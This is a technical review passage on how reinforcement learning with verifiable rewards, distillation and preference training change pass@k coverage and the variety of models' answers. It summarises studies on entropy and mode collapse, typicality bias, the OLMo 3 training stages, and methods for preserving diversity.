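With 100 attempts, the model almost certainly solves the easier problem both before and after training, so the improvement there makes almost no difference. On the harder problem, training lowers the chance of at least one success from $1-0.98^{100}$, about 87 percent, to $1-0.999^{100}$, about 10 percent. The trained model is ahead for up to three attempts and behind from the fourth onwards.

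In general, a small change $\Delta p$ in the chance of solving a problem changes pass@k on that problem by about

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\Delta p$$

With one attempt, the factor multiplying $\Delta p$ is 1 for every problem. With 100 attempts, it is about 13.5 when $p$ is 0.02 and almost zero when $p$ is 0.5. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, prove that pass@k on a single problem always moves in the same direction as accuracy on it. Average pass@k can therefore rise at small $k$ and fall at large $k$ only if the model gets better at some problems and worse at others.

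### Base models that overtake their RLVR versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at $k=128$. In one of the group's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

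Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not teach it new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RLVR version solved. The base model also gave high probability to the RLVR version's responses, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Lucky guessing can produce correct answers at large $k$, but it cannot fully explain why base models overtake their RLVR versions there. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one response with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR version for 23 of 25.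 On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Both samples were small. The base models also overtook their RLVR versions in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports that the measure's creators argue that RLVR does improve valid reasoning.

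### How large the loss is

Yang also tested whether the reported crossings are statistically sound. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ are computed from the same responses, so separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang compared each trained model with its base model on the same problems, and counted a crossing only when there was clear evidence that the trained model led at small $k$ and trailed at larger $k$.

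Of nine public RLVR models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one met this standard, and it did so narrowly. None did after a correction for running many tests. Four of the nine had been among Yue and colleagues' main examples, and all four curves visibly crossed. But these tests could easily miss a small loss. For one model, Yang estimates that 1,000 problems gave only a 21 percent chance of detecting such a loss.

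The token limit matters because graders count an unfinished response as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, R1-Distill-1.5B reached the limit in 31 percent of its responses, compared with 12 percent for DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model trained from it. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens, where R1-Distill-1.5B could finish more of its solutions.

Yang then tested four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. The table shows each model's change from its base model, in percentage points.

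| RLVR model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The losses for the two smaller models are statistically clear. The larger models show no reliable loss, so RLVR does not always reduce coverage.

### Why some hard problems get worse

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to the fact that GRPO cannot learn from groups in which every response fails. Hard problems often produce such groups, so the updates come mostly from easier problems in the batch. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, those updates can make correct answers to hard problems even rarer.

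Kim and colleagues sampled 256 responses per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before and after RLVR. The success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times.

The evidence that RLVR made the model worse at the hardest questions is weaker. Of 18 test questions that the base model had solved one to four times, the trained model never solved three. But even without training, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a question would fail all 256 new attempts 37 percent of the time. Pass@256 on the test set fell only from 97.2 to 97.0 percent.

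Yang found that training can make a model better at one problem and worse at another that was equally hard for it before. R1-Distill-1.5B solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL-1.5B, which was trained from it, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. For both DeepScaleR and ProRL, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one success to none. On these problems, more than half of the trained models' responses gave the same wrong answer. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of several of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17 percent of the time.

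### Entropy collapse

RLVR also narrows the range of responses a model gives to a single problem. Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's output is, and its sharp fall during training is called entropy collapse.

The policy gradient tends to favor methods the model already uses often, even when the reward treats correct methods equally. Suppose a model uses one correct method 30 percent of the time, another 3 percent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Its average reward is 0.33, so both methods have an advantage of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. If each method had its own logit, the expected gradient on that logit would be the method's probability times its advantage, which is 0.20 for the common method and 0.02 for the rare one. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows with each update.

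In four GRPO runs that Yang trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average number of distinct final answers per problem fell from 18 to about 4. Many of the lost answers were wrong, so some of this reduction is useful.

Low entropy does not fully explain the loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised an RLVR model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large $k$. They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, including DAPO, and found only small differences. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty is partly meant to preserve variety.

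### Whether RLVR adds new solutions

If RLVR only made existing solutions more frequent, SFT on a model's own correct answers might have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on up to eight correct responses per question, either from the model or from its RLVR-trained version.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
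| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model after SFT on its own answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| RLVR model | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| RLVR model after SFT on its own answers | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Base model after SFT on the RLVR model's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Training the base model on its own correct answers helped almost only on the training questions, while training it on the RLVR model's answers gave it nearly the whole gain from RLVR. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produced good responses that the base model had not been writing. These responses were not noticeably longer, and they contained fewer words such as "wait". The result shows that typical correct responses improved, but it doesn't rule out that the base model could sometimes write the better ones, because a random selection of its correct answers would contain few examples of a rare method.

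Other experiments found that the base model could usually reach the same answers as the trained model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts.

On harder problems, RLVR produces some real gains, but the losses can outweigh them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in RLVR training, but as training continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Yang's figures imply a similar balance. DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its base model had never solved in 128 attempts, but failed 33 that the base model had solved.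 Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, but a fall in total coverage does not mean that the model learned nothing new.

### When distillation widens coverage

A teacher's text can contain solutions that the student would almost never find. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek-AI made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into that base model. The distilled model stayed clearly above the base model at every $k$ they tested, but an RLVR version of the same base model did not.

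Kim and colleagues asked whether this benefit comes from the teacher's way of reasoning or from new knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but only for questions the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60 to 68 percent. But at large $k$, the trained student did no better than the base model, and sometimes did worse.

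R1-Distill-1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 samples, solved a wider range of problems than its base model. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the base model, whose score was no higher with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens this range only when it gives the model new knowledge.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The student that learned only from QwQ-32B had at most 30,000 examples, and the two students had different teachers. The gap on AIME 2025 is only four problems out of 30. The experiments covered two small models and only mathematics.

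SFT can narrow coverage too. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that pass@k fell quickly during SFT as pass@1 improved, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore it. But in Yang's experiments, SFT on reference solutions increased coverage. After 4,096 attempts at each of the hard problems in a set of 3,000, the SFT model solved 24 more problems than the base model. The four GRPO runs solved 10 to 17 fewer than the base model, though the run with the clearest loss gained 23 points in pass@1, about twice as much as SFT.

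### Coverage after on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student trains on text it generates itself, so it gets no new solutions directly from the teacher. Ge and colleagues tested eight student-teacher pairs. Pass@1 rose in all eight, but coverage fell in three of the four mathematics pairs. The table shows pass@k at the largest number of attempts, which was 1,024 for mathematics and factual questions and 128 or 512 for programming.

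| Task | Student | Teacher | Pass@k before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | 73.3 → 65.4 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-7B | 87.5 → 83.5 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 87.5 → 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 79.2 → 83.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3 → 59.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | 52.3 → 70.1 |
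| Factual questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | 29.1 → 38.0 |
| Factual questions | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 29.1 → 37.6 |

All five pairs that gained coverage had Qwen3-1.7B as the student, so the results may depend on the student as much as on the subject. The mathematics tests had only 130 problems, and the smallest drop amounts to three or four of them. When the Qwen3 developers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, distillation slightly raised pass@64 on the AIME contests, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

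Distillation can cause a loss even when the teacher is better on every problem. Ge and colleagues prove this with a two-problem example. On the easier problem, the student is right 30 percent of the time and the teacher 50 percent. The harder problem has three possible answers. The last column shows how reverse KL pushes each answer's logit, calculated with the formula given earlier for OPD.

| Answer to the harder problem | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push from reverse KL |
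|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.001 | 0.002 | +0.001 |
| Common wrong answer | 0.899 | 0.997 | +0.42 |
| Other wrong answer | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.42 |

The teacher is twice as likely as the student to be right, but it also gives one wrong answer much more probability than the other. Most of the update moves probability between the two wrong answers. The correct answer's logit rises slightly, but the common wrong answer gains so much that the correct answer's probability falls. After one small step, the student is right 30.6 percent of the time on the easier problem and 0.097 percent on the harder one. Mean pass@1 rises from 15.1 to 15.3 percent, while mean pass@1,024 falls from 82.1 to 81.4 percent.

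A student that matched this teacher exactly would improve at every $k$. Real training stops well before that point, and updates on one problem also affect others. The mathematics teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed their coverage.

Developers can consider how many attempts ($k$) they plan to allow per problem when they choose a teacher. Ge and colleagues score the student's existing responses with two candidate teachers and measure which teacher gives correct responses higher scores relative to wrong ones. This measure gives more weight to hard problems when $k$ is large. It picked the teacher that led to higher pass@k in 148 of 177 comparisons. It cannot use problems that the student never solves, although those matter most for widening coverage.

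### Ways to preserve or widen coverage

Stopping training earlier is the simplest remedy. In Chen and colleagues' main run, extending training from 5 to 20 epochs (passes through the training problems) raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues also give the most weight to problems where no sampled response succeeds. A problem with even one success in eight responses probably already has a pass@256 close to 1, so further training on it adds little coverage. When every sampled response to a problem is wrong, they give each one a reward of −1 and do not subtract the group's average. This makes those responses less likely and leaves more probability for others. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent, and all the trained models used a method that reduces the weight of successes.

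| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| 5 epochs | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| Extra weight on unsolved problems | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

An ordinary policy gradient did worse, with pass@256 falling to 68.7 percent on OlympiadBench and 72.4 percent on Minerva. The extra weight on unsolved problems preserved coverage but lowered accuracy by one or two points. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

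Other researchers reward pass@k directly, which multiplies a problem's usual update by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, by the formula above. With $k=8$, a problem that the model solves 2 percent of the time gets about 110 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Training still requires an occasional success, so this weighting cannot by itself help with problems the model never solves.

Developers can also add a reward for entropy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a single entropy setting works poorly for this purpose, because easy prompts benefit from more predictable responses while prompts at the edge of the model's ability need more varied ones.

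Longer reinforcement learning is a more disputed remedy. ProRL's developers argue that prolonged training on many kinds of task expands the range of problems a model can solve. In Yang's test on competition mathematics, ProRL had the largest gain in accuracy but still lost coverage. On programming problems, with an 8,000-token limit, it gained accuracy with no reliable loss of coverage. Neither test covers all the kinds of task ProRL trained on, so its developers could still be right about the others.

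Another approach uses a teacher only where the policy fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained each of five models for three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 responses per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then applied SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and afterward trained the model with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

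Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable. The totals imply that 38 previously solved problems were no longer solved.

Some of this gain may come from better formatting or shorter responses. One starting model, a distilled 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, scored 0 percent on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although R1-Distill-7B scored 55.5 percent in DeepSeek-AI's tests. This suggests that the evaluation cut off the model's responses or failed to extract its answers. Cai and colleagues also did not report a run with the teacher's solutions alone, so the curriculum's contribution is unclear.

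### When lost coverage matters

Coverage matters when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. A developer with a reliable test suite can generate 100 patches and use any that passes. A search for a formal proof works the same way, because one valid proof is enough. In the two-problem example, training would make such a search much less likely to succeed on the harder problem.

Lost coverage can also make further reinforcement learning harder. When the chance of solving the harder problem falls from 2 to 0.1 percent, the share of 16-response groups with at least one success falls from 28 to 1.6 percent. A developer who plans several stages of training therefore has reason to measure pass@k after each stage and keep earlier checkpoints.

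Pass@1 matters more to a user who sees only one answer. The RLVR version may be the better choice even with several attempts. In Yang's tests, DeepScaleR and ProRL were both clearly ahead of their base model for at least the first 10 attempts.

Majority voting returns the most common answer, so rare correct responses add little to its accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RLVR raised the accuracy of a vote among 256 responses from 72.0 to 80.8 percent, although pass@256 did not improve.

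## What training does to the variety of open-ended answers

On problems with one right answer, lost variety matters mainly when it removes a correct solution. A request for a story, a gift idea or an opinion has many good answers, and a model that gives everyone the same one leaves out most of them. Preference training tends to make such answers less varied. SFT teaches a model to match the variety of its examples, so training on text from one or two teachers can also reduce variety. Changes to the training or the prompt can restore some of it, but how much depends heavily on the measure used.

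### How researchers measure variety

The usual method is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them.

| What researchers compare | How | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Count the distinct words and short phrases | One idea in many wordings |
| Meaning | Turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and average the distances between them | Features that the embedding barely reflects, such as the shape of a plot |
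| Distinct ideas | Group responses that amount to the same answer and count the groups | Differences within a group; the count depends on where the grouping model draws the line |
| Opinions | Compare how often two responses agree with how often two people agree | Which opinions they hold, and the reasons behind them |

Post-training can make a model's answers more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a pretrained model with stories from its post-trained version. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

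Opinions are easier to count. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. Two random respondents choose the same option with probability $0.55^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 \approx 0.375$. The inverse, about 2.7, is the effective number of opinions. A model that picks the leading option 99 percent of the time has an effective number of 1.02. A model can match the respondents' effective number without matching their views, for example by swapping the shares of the most and least popular options.

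Random text looks varied by most of these measures. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) try to avoid this by measuring how well a pretrained model predicts one response given the others, then lowering the score of implausible text. They tested the measure on sets of five short texts, either different continuations of a story or paraphrases of one continuation. In its best test, the measure distinguished the two kinds of set 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.7 percent for an embedding measure. However, embeddings are well suited to detecting paraphrases, so this test gives little evidence about subtler kinds of sameness.

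### How a small majority becomes near certainty

Suppose a model is equally likely to suggest coffee or tea, and 60 percent of people prefer the answer "coffee". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two answers is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective multiplies the odds of coffee by

$$e^{0.41/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

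With $\beta = 1$, the odds become 1.5, and the model suggests coffee 60 percent of the time, as people would. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and the model suggests coffee 98 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other majorities.

| People who prefer coffee | Optimal share of coffee, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
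| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. DPO has the same optimum and therefore the same problem. Real training stops short of the optimum but still moves toward it, even when the reward model matches people's preferences perfectly.

Sharpening a majority preference can correct errors, for example when 40 percent of raters were hurried and chose the worse of two explanations. But when people simply have different tastes, it serves the minority badly, as when 40 percent of people like tea and the model almost never suggests it. Slocum and colleagues used a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

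Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty also passes the leanings of the starting (reference) model on to the trained policy. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer tea, but the reference model suggests it only 5 percent of the time. The optimal policy then suggests tea about 7 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 75 percent with $\beta = 0.1$, rather than 60 percent.

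### Whether the objective itself is at fault

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even a perfect optimizer would produce narrow output, because the target itself is narrow. Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few typical responses. One reason for it is that small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability, as with coffee and tea. The other is that responses with equal rewards keep their proportions from the reference model, as the correct answers to the shop question did. When people like both drinks equally, tea stays at 5 percent for every value of $\beta$.

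GX-Chen and colleagues show that a reward objective with a forward KL penalty can also have a narrow target distribution, even though forward KL tends to be mode-covering in distillation.

Researchers disagree about which term of the training objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward and treats the penalty as limiting the loss. The second account better explains the pressure toward a single answer, because without the penalty, maximizing expected reward would leave only the majority answer even if people preferred it by just 51 to 49.

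Slocum and colleagues, however, identify a real defect in the KL penalty. It rewards both varied output and output the reference model finds likely, and a single coefficient, $\beta$, controls both terms. A developer who raises $\beta$ to keep more variety therefore also ties the policy more closely to the reference model's tendencies, including those that post-training was supposed to change.

### A taste for familiar text

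Preference data can favour some answers simply because they are familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people judged text that was familiar or easy to read as truer and better. To model the effect, they add a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

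Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, the pretrained model's probability stands in for familiarity, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the bias. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\tau/\beta}\; \exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the pretrained model is twice as likely to write the familiar one. If $\tau$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the familiar joke becomes four times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.02$, the exponent is 6 and it becomes 64 times as likely. The bias breaks ties, so it matters most for requests with many equally good answers.

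To test for the bias, the researchers used a dataset in which people had rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated $\tau$ was 0.57 when one pretrained model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

The evidence for the direction of the bias is better than the evidence for its size. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear text may also be more typical, so the estimate may partly reflect a preference for clarity. The fit also used log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per token gives an exponent of only about 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is a mild sharpening. Separately,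 *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

### Following the loss through OLMo 3

For several years, researchers mostly blamed RLHF for the loss of variety. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did, both for a single document and across documents. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Later work pointed to different stages. Variety fell most at DPO in one study of storytelling and at SFT in studies of reasoning.

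Karouzos and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data. They used OLMo 3, whose developers released the 7-billion-parameter model after every stage of post-training, in three branches:

- The reasoning branch began with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- The general branch used the same three methods, but its SFT stage had about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, without reasoning traces.
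- The RL-only branch applied RLVR directly to the pretrained model, with six versions for different kinds of reward and lengths of training.

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt from 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning and compared the final answers, using measures of wording, meaning, logical contradiction and effective number of responses. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning remained, averaged over the tasks.

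| Branch | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| General | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL only | | | 93% |

SFT on traces from two teachers thus removed 62 percent of the reasoning branch's variety. The broader SFT left the general branch 38 percent below the pretrained model, and its largest later loss came at DPO, which removed another 23 points. DPO removed only 4 points from the reasoning branch, which had already lost most of its variety. Both branches ended at about the same level. The measured effect of DPO can therefore be small or large depending on the training before it, which may explain why earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages.

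RLVR slightly increased the variety of answers from the reasoning branch and slightly reduced it in the general one. But when Khoriaty and colleagues tested the older OLMo 2, variety fell at every stage, including RLVR.

The RL-only models kept far more variety, but they also improved much less. They scored between 50 and 61 percent on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56 percent for the pretrained model, 80 percent for the general model and 93 percent for the reasoning model. When an AI judge compared their stories with the pretrained model's, they won only about half the time. They may have stayed varied partly because training changed them so little. The type of reward also mattered, as models trained on instruction-following checks kept 99 percent of the variety on average and models trained on code tests kept 88 percent.

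### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct responses only, for six tasks with automatic checks. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct responses. The share that remained was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on one programming test and under 10 percent on another.

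Stories have no such check. The pretrained model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with 2.6 after the full reasoning or general training. But an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. A trained model is probably better for a reader who wants one story, but it may not be for a teacher who wants 16 different examples for a class.

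Some of the largest losses of variety were on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and disputed topics, the reasoning model's answers lost 78 percent of their variety in meaning. They still contradicted one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different positions or being inconsistent. The general model's answers contradicted one another less, which suggests that its positions had converged as well as its wording.

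### What the OLMo 3 comparison cannot separate

The general branch started its SFT from the reasoning branch's SFT checkpoint, not from the pretrained model. That checkpoint had already lost 62 percent of its variety, and the broader data restored about 24 points, or roughly 40 percent of the loss. The experiment therefore shows that broader SFT can partly reverse a loss of variety, but not how much variety the same data would have preserved if SFT had started from the pretrained model.

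The two SFT datasets also differed in their prompts, the number of teachers and whether they contained reasoning traces. Any of these could explain the difference. The DPO datasets differed too. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to use more than one or two teachers. This is sensible, but this comparison cannot prove it.

The researchers also suggest removing the KL penalty, as in the RL-only branch. But the other two branches had no KL penalty in their RLVR stage either, so its absence cannot explain why the RL-only models stayed more varied.

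To test whether the reasoning format caused the loss of variety, the researchers made the reasoning models answer directly. Variety in the final answers did not meaningfully recover. The largest change was on stories, where the distance in meaning rose by 0.046, far less than the 0.34 lost in training. Accuracy on the checkable tasks fell by 8 to 32 percent. The narrowing is in the model's learned probabilities and does not come from reasoning before an answer.

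### Fine-tuning towards human variety

SFT does not always reduce the variety of a model's answers. In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups would. They divided how often two of a model's answers agreed by how often two people's answers agreed. A ratio of 1 means human-level variety, and a higher ratio means less. Three of the four models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10 percent of human-level variety on all three surveys.

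Training on a small dataset could initially move a model further from human variety. Qwen3.5-2B began close to human variety, but early training pushed its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data corrected it.

Models' output can also be too varied. This happened when the researchers trained tiny models on very small samples of an artificial language. On human data, the study found excess variety mostly before fine-tuning. Two Qwen models initially wrote programs more varied in structure than people's, with ratios as low as 0.74, and fine-tuning brought the ratios closer to 1.

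There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's, and $C$ is the chance that two answers from the same distribution agree, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

With a KL divergence of 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. SFT lowers this divergence, so with enough data the model has to reproduce the variety of its source. It becomes as varied as the respondents when trained on thousands of survey answers, but as narrow as the teachers' text when trained on the output of two related teachers. In preference training, by contrast, the target is narrower than people's preferences when $\beta$ is below 1, and more data only brings the model closer to that target.

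The surveys offered fixed options, and a population's choices among them are much easier to learn than the range of stories it might write. The result is strongest as evidence about imitating a known group.

### Whether a prompt can bring back a minority view

A model that gives the majority view by default may still be able to express another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested how long that ability lasts. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one end, then asked them to answer according to the other.

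With SFT, the default changed first, and the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the opposing side when instructed faded more gradually, until they chose the favoured side whatever the prompt requested. Both effects appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and on topics absent from the training data. The ability faded further with more training steps and, for DPO and RLHF, with a weaker KL penalty.

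Free-form answers stayed varied for longer. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training.

When the models failed, they usually could not tell which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, they could tell but refused to give it. Dierking and colleagues then took Llama-3.1 models with almost no ability to follow the opposing view and briefly trained them to match answers with views. Afterward, the models followed a requested view more than 90 percent of the time and mostly kept their trained default. The original ability probably had not been erased, since it returned so quickly, but some of the recovery may be due to similar wording in the matching questions and the instructions.

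These experiments were deliberately one-sided. Ordinary post-training mixes many goals, so a released model may lose much less variety. A developer can check by testing both what the model says by default and whether it gives a minority view when asked.

### Training methods that preserve variety

Sampling at a higher temperature is the simplest way to get more varied output, but it can damage the text. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature it kept giving the doctor the same name, and at 1.4 the names varied but some sentences broke down into non-words.

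Their alternative, soft preference learning, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate coefficients, $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness to the reference model. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

In the coffee example with $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary training also sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, and 98 percent of the answers are coffee. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers the share to 88 percent, and raising it to 1 restores 60 percent. The stories became more varied at $\alpha = 2\beta$, with much less damage than at the higher temperature. Quality fell when $\alpha$ was very large, so the best setting lay between ordinary training and an exact match with people's preferences.

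Xiao and colleagues derived a similar method and measured how far each trained policy diverged from its reward model's preferences. The divergence fell 29 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41 percent for the smaller OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68, but it remained large for both.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method raises the reward of good responses that the reference model seldom writes, by just enough to make them as likely as a common good response. If tea and coffee are equally good answers but tea starts at 5 percent and coffee at 95, then with $\beta = 0.1$ tea needs a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln(95/5) \approx 0.29$. They report more variety with no loss of quality on language tasks and in molecule design.

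*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but chooses training pairs that favour good answers the model rarely gives. The method samples a pool of responses and scores them with a reward model. The preferred response is the most unusual of the high-scoring responses, and the rejected response is the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones.

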